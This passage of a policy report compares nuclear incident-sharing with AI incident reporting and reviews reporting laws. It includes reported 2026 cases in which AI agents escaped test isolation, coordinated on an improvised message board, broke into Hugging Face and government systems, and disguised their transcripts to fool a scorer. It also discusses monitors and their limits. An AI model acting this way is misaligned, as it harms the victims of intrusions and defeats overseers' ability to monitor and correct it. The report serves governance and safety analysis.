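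| Dataset | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than random guessing would predict. In the third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the differences between their ratings and human ratings were also correlated.

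The researchers then asked which pairs agreed most. Models from the same company did, as one would expect, but so did models that were simply more accurate. On Helm, the predicted agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies is 0.602. Their statistical model adds the following if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average:

0.602 + 0.055 + 0.054 + 0.026 = 0.737

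Sharing a company adds only 0.022. The order is reversed on Hugging Face, where the same gain in accuracy adds 0.050, a shared company 0.066 and a shared architecture 0.076. A shared company or architecture clearly still matters, but the best models can fail in the same way without either.

These figures probably overstate how much the models have in common. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make some of the wrong answers tempting, so models can easily agree more often than random guessing would predict. Some questions are also faulty. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and found cases where they agreed because the test was flawed. Faulty questions could also explain part of the link with accuracy. As models improve, a larger share of the questions they still "fail" will be those with a wrong answer key, and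 good models will agree on those.

The objection about tempting answers applies less to studies of computer code, because a program can go wrong in many ways and the model is not given a list of wrong answers to choose from. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews two such studies. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, running 23 models between them, write 48 versions of a program from the same specification, and found that the versions' failures overlapped substantially. Nogueira and colleagues gave 224 problems to twelve models, and found that programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the expected gain in reliability, because the programs often shared the same mistake.

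A simulation of financial markets produced a similar pattern. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies had more correlated errors than two weaker models from the same company. When the models received misleading information, their mistakes coincided and tracking error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Tracking error measures how far the market strays from where it should be. The paper leaves open whether the same happens outside simulated markets, so the result is not a forecast for hospitals or laboratories.

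Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, studied the behaviour closest to what an incident database would cover. They tested 24 leading models for honesty, safety, manipulation, robustness, acceptance of human correction, and scheming. Their 904 scenarios included conflicting instructions, simulated tools, and pressure that built up over several turns. Most models had consistent weaknesses across all six categories, and even the best had gaps in some. Models that did well in one category tended to do well in the others.

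This supports sharing reports between developers, because a scenario that triggers misbehavior in one model has a reasonable chance of triggering it in another. It does not show that the models misbehave for the same reason. The general pattern could arise if some developers put more effort into safety training than others. Similar incidents at several developers in 2026 fit this pattern, but they also don't show whether the causes are the same.

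### Symptoms, causes and remedies

Two models can fail in the same way for different reasons. One agent might submit a real form because it confused two web addresses, and another because it had learned to finish the task regardless of the consequences. The incident reports would look almost identical, but making the addresses clearer would fix only the first problem.

Some evidence suggests that causes overlap too. Inputs designed to fool one model often fool others, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites work showing that this happens to the extent that the models share structure. Researchers can predict this from how similarly the models respond to small changes in an input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways, which could give them the same vulnerabilities. That is a plausible reason for the shared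 errors, but it is too general to explain why a particular agent left its test environment.

A database could be useful even if its members shared only the symptoms of failures. The NRC's first notice on Barsebäck was two pages long, imposed no requirements and prescribed no repair. In it, the NRC described what had happened, gave the quantities of insulation and the time it took to block the strainers, and asked licensees to consider whether the same could happen at their plants. An AI report would serve the same purpose if it let another developer reproduce the test. It would have to include the model's instructions and permissions, the number of runs and the number of failures.

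*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier research that a difference in provider or model family is not a reliable sign that two models will fail independently. The coordinator should therefore send the test to every participating developer, including those whose models appear unrelated.

Readers who know why a failure happened can work out where else to look. In 1993 strainers clogged at Perry, an American plant, and this time the fibres came from temporary air filters that someone had dropped into the pool. Particles of rust and other corrosion caught on the fibres and made the blockage worse. An operator who understood Barsebäck as a problem with fibres in the water, rather than only with mineral wool, would have checked the filters. AI incident reports that omit causes would leave developers guarding only against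 the exact form of the last incident.

A common remedy is the least necessary of the three. The NEA's experts concluded that differences between plants ruled out any single remedy for the strainer problem, but the exchange of experience was still valuable. AI developers could likewise each find their own remedy, as long as they could test whether it worked.

They should be careful about leaving that test to another AI model. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because the judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A developer that relied on such a judge could close an incident while the fault was still there. Petrova and Burden checked their AI judges against human ratings, and an exchange could require its members to do the same.

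The NEA's review found that systems for sharing nuclear operating experience provided poor follow-up information, so readers often could not learn what became of a corrective action. This weakness would do more damage in AI. A report on a strainer still stays accurate until someone changes the equipment, but a report on an AI model could be out of date after the next round of training. The AI entry would have to stay open, and the developer would have to rerun the test on each new model and record how often the old behaviour came back.

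## AI reporting law: who must report, and to whom

Developers are unlikely to report failures, or to rerun old tests on every new model, unless someone can compel them to. Nuclear regulators get that power by licensing plants. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have instead passed laws that require the companies training the largest AI models to report incidents, without requiring them to hold a licence. A reporting duty can replace a licence only if a regulator can also inspect records and order changes. The American state laws give regulators little power to do either, and their definitions of a reportable incident exclude most of what a nuclear plant must report.

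### Three American states

California's SB 53 came first. It applies to any "frontier developer", a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that such a developer must report:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
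- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm. The term covers the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury.
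- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same four, as the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* show. On the natural reading, an agent that escaped and did $900 million of damage without hurting anybody would meet none of the first three. The fourth requires no harm, so it comes closest to covering near misses. But the developer must judge for itself whether the deception made a catastrophe more likely, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that it did not. None of the three laws defines "loss of control".

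Their deadlines differ more than their definitions.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Normal deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027 | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
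| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting*, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company can't postpone the deadline by keeping its internal investigation open. In California, the period starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room to dispute when it began.

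The reports can contain very little detail. California and New York ask for the date, the reason the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Neither state asks for the cause, the lessons or the repair, which are the parts of a nuclear report that other plants use. A developer may amend its report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to. If California forwarded one of these reports to Japan, officials there would learn that an incident had occurred but very little about how to prevent a similar one.

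The receiving offices are also much weaker than a nuclear regulator. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but the reporting provisions do not let it read a company's logs or order a repair. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences a report will have. Companies that break California's law face penalties of up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50, and New York's attorney general can sue for civil penalties, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. These penalties deter companies from withholding reports only if someone is likely to find out.

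Illinois has gone furthest towards checking developers' compliance. The governor signed its law in July 2026, but many of the duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year and give it access to the necessary records. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its published safety framework, which must cover how it identifies and responds to critical incidents. The audit could reveal unreported incidents, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor and may redact the copy of the audit report that goes to the state.

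Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* provides for a public list of large developers that have filed disclosure statements, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to file. The list is a little like a list of licensees and will be useful for identifying developers, but they won't need New York's permission to train models.

None of these laws sets up a way to send reports to other countries. California and Illinois let officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government. New York's phrase "other governmental entities" might include a foreign regulator, though its drafters probably had American agencies in mind. A California report would most likely have to go through the federal government before it reached another country.

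### The European Union and China

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to the nuclear arrangement because one office receives reports for the whole Union. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act also lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it, so a company that reports an incident has to expect questions.

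The definition is again the problem. A "serious incident" is one that leads to death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta point out that an AI agent could break into another company's systems without causing any of these. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. GovAI adds that the European rules require neither an independent outside investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. The European regulator could therefore collect good reports but has no clear duty to pass them on.

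China's reporting rules apply to network incidents rather than to AI models. Under the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, in force since November 2025, network operators must report serious incidents within one hour for critical infrastructure and within four hours for most other operators. A hospital would have to report an AI agent that crippled its records system, but a developer whose agent misbehaved without harming a network probably would not have to report it. This complicates an exchange between states, because Chinese and Californian reports about the same event might come from different companies and describe different parts of it.

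### Washington's demand and its voluntary practices

According to Fischer and Presta, no US federal statute clearly requires a company to report that its AI agent has broken out. But in October 2026 a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for advanced AI.) Hoefer reports that days later the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to work out how laboratories should report incidents to federal officials.

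If that process works, it could give the United States the single reporting office it lacks. Choosing a defence official may cause difficulty later, because foreign governments would have to trust a military department to pass on reports about powerful American models.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is the most useful federal document so far, but it is voluntary. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. The definition applies even if nobody outside the company is affected. Actions that an attacker induced, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, do not count as the primary cause of a control incident.

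A separate definition covers near misses, which are events that stopped short of a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Developers can report both to the three agencies. The practices also include keeping evidence, analysing root causes and writing up lessons, so a company that followed them would produce a report much closer to a nuclear one than to a Californian one.

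They also provide the written baseline that nuclear criteria depend on. Developers should give each agent instructions that state the scope of its task and any restrictions, and limit its network access to an approved list where possible. An investigator could then check the agent's actions against that list without deciding how much harm those actions did.

Federal guidance like this could become partly binding through state law. All three states let officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as their own. In California and New York, a developer that then declares it will follow the designated federal standard breaks state law if it doesn't. So federal officials could write one reporting standard and rely on the states to enforce it, at least against companies that opted in. The guidance would still need deadlines and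 would have to cover everything the states cover.

### Control over releases as a kind of licence

Critics of the Trump administration argue that the United States already licenses advanced AI without calling it licensing. An executive order in June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models, which the administration finalised in August but did not publish. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also describes it as a de facto licensing system, and asks which models it covers and who may see its terms.

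Two episodes support them. In June the government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Later that month, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). A company that expects such restrictions will ask the government for permission, whatever the framework is called.

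Just Security noted in June that the order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing, which the administration could not lawfully have created without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) judged that the order created a framework for workable regulation but failed to make it mandatory.

For incident reporting, what a company must do after release matters more than whether "licence" is a fair word for the arrangement. A nuclear licence lasts as long as the plant runs, and its written conditions include reporting. The federal framework is mainly a check before release, and its conditions are secret. It could keep a dangerous model off the market and still give the government no information about how customers' agents behave once a model is released.

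The ban on Fable 5 may discourage reporting. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the government apparently acted without formal tests or agreed thresholds, after Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Nuclear regulators can also close a plant, but plant managers know in advance what would lead to a closure. A developer that sees one report lead to an unpredictable ban has good reason to withhold its own findings. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, foreign officials who read an incident report could not test the model themselves.

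Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something much closer to a nuclear licence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Evaluators would work inside the laboratories, and the government could block risky training. Like the American inspectors stationed at reactors, the evaluators could compare a company's report with what they had seen. The government's power to block training would give managers a reason to answer the evaluators. This is still a proposal from the head of one of the companies it would cover, and it would help an exchange only if the evaluators could also pass on what they learned about incidents.

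### Serious harm against near misses

The founders of the nuclear exchange wanted reports of failed equipment and unexpected conditions before anybody was hurt, while AI legislators have mostly asked for reports of injuries that have already happened. The table compares the main kinds of event.

| Event | Nuclear exchange | State laws | EU AI Act | Federal practices (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
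| Serious harm | Included | Included, some of it only above a very high threshold | Included | Included if an agent acted without instruction |
| A safeguard fails and nobody suffers harm | Included if significant | Only if the model deceived its developer and catastrophic risk rose | Disputed | Included if an agent's significant actions compromised it |
| A near miss | Included | Not included as such | Not included | Included |
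| A condition that nobody had analysed | Included if significant | Not included | Not included | Included only if it created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident |

As an example of the last row, suppose a developer discovers that its monitoring software has never recorded what agents do in one part of its network, though no agent is known to have misbehaved there. At a nuclear plant, a comparable gap in the safety analysis could be reportable on its own, because other plants may have copied the same assumption. Under the state laws, the AI developer could fix the gap without telling anyone, even if its competitors use the same software.

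The recommendations in GovAI's September 2026 brief, by Zaheed Kara, would bring AI law much closer to the nuclear list. The first two would require companies to report near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The states already ask whether an incident involved internal use, so such events are missing from their files mainly because of the harm threshold.

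Three more recommendations would help investigators find out what happened. Developers would have to preserve specified data, AI agents would have to be easier to trace to whoever runs them, and independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Tracing has no real counterpart in the nuclear rules, because a reactor's operator is already known. GovAI also wants regulators to try safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. Finally, developers would have to plan repairs, regulators would check that they had made them, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry. Nuclear operators and regulators already do most of this.

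The usual objection to a broad reporting duty is that it would generate many reports from which little could be learned. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), warned that sweeping requirements would burden developers and could backfire. He preferred to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. The nuclear exchange avoids an excess of uninformative reports because national coordinators pass on few of the events that plants report. But trained staff select those events, and an emergency agency that also handles floods and fires may not have anyone who can tell an important AI near miss from a trivial one.

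In the same article, Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, proposed a compromise in which companies would have to report deaths, disrupted infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, but could choose whether to report near misses. Such a law would be easier to pass, but it would leave companies in control of information about near misses, roughly as they are today, and those are the events others could learn the most from.

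Thierer also worried about lawsuits. Jeanmarie replied that reporting lowers a company's legal risk, because the record shows that it monitored its products and made improvements. That's right if the company acted on what it learned. But if it knew about a fault for months and did nothing, its report would give plaintiffs proof of that, and Hoefer notes that prosecutors and regulators could also use a candid report. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but that is much narrower than protection in court. New York's law expressly does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*. GovAI's safe harbour is meant to address this problem. Without something like it, a wider duty to report may produce more reports with less information in them.

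### Who is the operator?

At a nuclear plant, the company that knows about a fault is also the one that must report it. With AI, these can be different companies. Suppose a bank buys a payments agent that a software firm built on a frontier developer's model, and the agent sends money to the wrong accounts. The bank sees the missing money, but the software firm wrote the agent's instructions, and the developer that trained the model may never hear about the error.

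All three state laws require the developer to report, but it can't report an incident it hasn't discovered. The bank and the software firm may report, as any member of the public may, and the receiving office "may" read their reports but doesn't have to. The federal practices refer instead to an "operator" who sets the agent's limits. In this example, that could be the software firm, which defined the task, or the bank, which gave the agent access to its accounts. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as future work.

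California and Illinois encourage but do not require frontier developers to report incidents caused by their models that fall below the computing threshold. Tech Policy Press describes computing power as "a screen, not a definition of risk", since companies can stay below the threshold, better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, and adjustments that take little computing power can change what a model does after training. The state laws count the computing power used for these adjustments, but it adds almost nothing to the total. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

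Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, propose different criteria: how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can control. Their memo, written for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University in response to New York's law, calls for reporting along the whole chain from developer to user. They note that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and that about half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments.

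One workable rule would define the operator as the organisation that gives an agent its permissions, and require it to tell both the regulator and the model's developer when the agent exceeds them. In the payments case, the operator would be the bank. The nuclear industry has always used contractors and suppliers, and the licence specifies who is responsible for them. A statute could do the same for AI. The drawback is that thousands of banks, hospitals and shops would have to report instead of a handful of laboratories, which strengthens Thierer's objection. Matias and Zhang want public infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, and a short form with a high enough threshold might keep the burden tolerable.

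### Open-weight models

The same rule would help when a hospital or bank runs an open-weight model, but it fails when nobody responsible is running the model. For example, people can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026, without telling Moonshot. Matias and Zhang point out that publishing a model's weights makes it harder for developers to observe incidents, and Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

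Publishing a model counts as "deploying" it under the state laws, so a developer they cover must still report incidents involving it, but has no way of knowing about most of them. The person who downloads the model usually has no duty to report. California and New York count only the computing power that a developer itself has used or plans to use, so someone who adapts a downloaded model with little computing power does not become a frontier developer.

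Moonshot's main chance to prevent misuse came before release. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). After release, the company can warn users about a fault and offer a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it, and nobody has a list of everyone who runs Kimi. A nuclear regulator, by contrast, can order every plant with a faulty valve to replace it.

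US federal controls don't fill the gap. The White House framework excludes open models and relies on cooperation that the White House does not expect from laboratories in adversarial nations, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Thorlin's *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) explains that a series of Supreme Court rulings has also left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. A reporting duty on organisations that run agents might be easier to defend in court than a restriction on publishing weights, because it would apply to how they use the model.

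A reporting law would still miss people who have no intention of obeying it. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm, probably only the victims would report it. China's approach, which requires the damaged network's operator to report, has an advantage over California's in this case. But a victim usually has only its own logs, which may show what the intruder did but not which model it used. Every government in an exchange could therefore receive the report before anyone knew which developer to ask about it.

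## The AI incidents of 2026: what a nuclear-style report would have captured

Hugging Face was in that position in July 2026. The company, which runs a platform where developers store and share AI models, caught an autonomous AI agent attacking its systems, contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement. When it published a notice on 16 July, it still did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

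OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since disclosed or confirmed several similar incidents, most of them during tests. There are now enough real, dated events to try the nuclear report form on AI.

### The incidents

OpenAI had been testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found ways to leave each other messages, got online and broke into outside services to look for help with the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, the same day agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. Staff connected the alarm to Hugging Face a day later.

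METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' records for the investigation.

OpenAI then reviewed older activity and in mid-August found another intrusion. On 18 June, one of its models had got into Australian government systems, including the portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that nobody believed the agent had reached personal information "at this stage". OpenAI told the government on 10 September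 in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox.

The Gemini intrusions happened earlier, in May. Irregular, an outside security firm, was testing Google's Gemini models and let them onto the open internet, apparently because it had set up the test wrongly. According to Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, the models broke into three companies' servers and reportedly took nothing. Google confirmed this in September. Fischer and Presta write that it had waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Sabin (2026) points out in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had until then been one of the few AI laboratories without a disclosed security lapse.

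Anthropic has disclosed several incidents of its own. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Another Claude model submitted the 20 visa applications. The State Department said its systems were never compromised, and Hoefer notes that this was not a conventional cyber intrusion, so a database that collected only security breaches would have missed it. In July a model also sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia.

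Three of these incidents have a fairly complete sequence of dates.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the developer told the organisation affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–12 July | 19–20 July | By 21 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September |
| Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October |

In each case the developer took longer to notice the incident than to tell anyone about it. Albanese's government heard about the Medicare intrusion 84 days after it happened, and for roughly 58 of those days OpenAI didn't know either. Only better monitoring can shorten the time it takes to notice an incident, because a reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't affect it.

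OpenAI's email to Australia would have met the OECD's original deadline for a short report, which was one month from discovery. The deadline could be that long because it applied to governments telling other governments what they had learned, after the plant had already alerted its own regulator. An organisation that an agent has broken into needs to hear the same day, while readers in other countries can wait for a good explanation. An AI exchange would therefore need a separate, faster channel for warning victims, and the database should not be judged by how well it does that job.

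### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what is known about these incidents comes from the companies whose models caused them. The incidents came to light only because a victim with good security staff, a newspaper, or a developer going through its old records noticed and reported them. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion during a review after the Hugging Face incident, and without that review it might still be unknown. Quiet intrusions into organisations with weak monitoring are probably missing from the list, so these cases are a poor basis for estimating how often such incidents happen or how serious they usually are.

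METR's investigation is the main exception to self-reporting, and METR openly describes its limits in the report. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI allowed them to examine the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they concentrated on the last week. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only that last week as the agreed period.) The earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the planned repairs were out of scope.

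OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also admits that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions. The worry is understandable because METR depends on invitations, whereas an American nuclear inspector has a legal right to read a plant's logs.

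Official scrutiny has been slower. According to GovAI, Californian officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below their state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office judged the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies requests for information on security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

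The Commission had not yet opened a formal investigation in early December, although Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Fischer and Presta describe its inquiry as one. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The companies have a serious legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. A nuclear regulator would not face this problem, since a reactor's licence covers tests as well as normal operation.

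### The Hugging Face incident in twelve fields

The table below puts the incident through the OECD's twelve fields.

| Nuclear field | Entry for the Hugging Face incident | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Plant, unit and licensee | OpenAI's internal test environment; no unit number | Needs translation |
| Date | 8–19 July, with early signs from 12 May | Easy, once somebody decides when it began |
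| Reactor type and manufacturer | An unreleased OpenAI research model (about 95% of the agents involved) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) | Needs translation |
| Authorised electrical output | Tens of thousands of agents launched, some using a very large amount of reasoning | Needs translation |
| Systems affected | OpenAI's software package service and a research cluster; Hugging Face's servers | Easy |
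| Condition beforehand | Reduced safeguards; no monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Easy |
| How staff detected it | Hugging Face caught the intrusion; a security alert at OpenAI followed | Easy |
| Exposure or release | Credentials and some private data taken; OpenAI's customer data unaffected | Needs translation |
| Description | A dated account of the main events | Easy, with some doubt about the records |
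| Causes | Four patterns of behaviour, and safeguards that OpenAI had not extended to these tests | Partly uncertain |
| Lessons | Monitor internal tests; give agents a safe way to abandon a task | Mostly easy |
| Actions | Stricter isolation, more monitoring, new training | Easy to list, but nobody knows whether they will last |

The first field, which names the plant in a nuclear report, should in an AI report identify the model together with its instructions, permissions, safeguards and the systems it can reach. The model's name alone is not enough, because the same model can behave very differently depending on what surrounds it. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise infrastructure, and found that the tendency could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

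Where a nuclear report would give the reactor type, OpenAI gives only a placeholder, Internal Model 1, and says the model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A laboratory in another country can't look up that model or check whether it has a similar one. It could check the package service, because that was another company's product and other laboratories may also use it. OpenAI told the manufacturer about one weakness in the product on 8 July, before the attack on Hugging Face began. Software makers have long had channels for receiving such reports, but no similar channel existed for telling other laboratories that agents had started leaving each other notes.

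The electrical output field in a nuclear report shows the size of the reactor. AI agents have no natural equivalent, but the number running, how long they ran and how much computing power they used would serve the same purpose. A developer would need these figures to know whether its own tests came close to the same conditions. OpenAI says that agents using an "incredibly large amount of reasoning effort" were mainly responsible, and METR notes that the company withheld some quantities as intellectual property.

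#### When did it begin?

How much a reporting system could have prevented depends on what OpenAI knew and when. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, and by 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission. An internal team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July agents' activity knocked out the package service, and security staff opened an incident the next day. They blocked one known route, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know that the message board existed or understand its importance.

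Under the nuclear criteria, the events of late May look like a reportable near miss. The one-month deadline for a short report would have fallen in late June, about two weeks before the July tests. The useful step would have been the much earlier screening, in which a nuclear plant's team asks what a fault could have caused and where else it might occur. Someone at OpenAI who had to answer those questions in writing would have had good reason to object to restarting the tests. Sending the report to Japan or France would not have protected Hugging Face, so the nuclear system would have helped here mainly through what it requires of the operator at home.

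The description field could be filled in more fully than one might expect. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, whereas nuclear investigators get no written record of what operators were thinking. METR estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of what agents did on the message board during the attack.

But some of the agents also tried to falsify that record. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to disguise what they had done. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contain disguised actions, all of them small experiments that were easy to spot, but it could not rule out more successful tampering. Nuclear plant equipment does not alter its own maintenance records, but AI agents can alter theirs, so an AI report form would need a line on how investigators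 checked that the records were genuine.

#### Cause and remedy

Some of the test's tasks were impossible, the agents rarely gave up, and the safeguards that would have caught them were switched off or missing. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. This is strong evidence that impossible tasks drove the agents to the message board. Other laboratories can check their own tests for such tasks.

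The agents' aim in attacking Hugging Face is less certain. OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly about finding out how the scorer worked, and less about stealing answers. The accounts overlap, because OpenAI also says that many agents already had the answer but kept going because they thought the scorer would reject it. They were wrong about the scorer, so the attack did not improve their scores. The agents' aim still affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would help if they were looking for solutions but do very little if they were trying to learn how the scorer worked.

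Root causes are harder still to establish. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. It believes this behaviour came from training in which agents were supposed to cooperate. That is plausible, but the rising rate does not show which part of the training was responsible, and METR did not investigate this. The cause of the hundredfold difference is also unclear, because OpenAI's figure combines the effects of ChatGPT's instructions and its surrounding software. A nuclear coordinator would probably send the report back and ask for the two effects to be separated.

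OpenAI has isolated its test systems more strictly, and it now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Other companies could copy these measures. OpenAI is also training its models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents, but nobody outside the company has yet shown how well that training works or whether it will carry over to later models.

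OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim deserves some caution because the company also says that it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. A monitor adjusted after an incident ought to catch that incident, but catching the next one, which may look different, is a harder test.

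### Which state would file the report?

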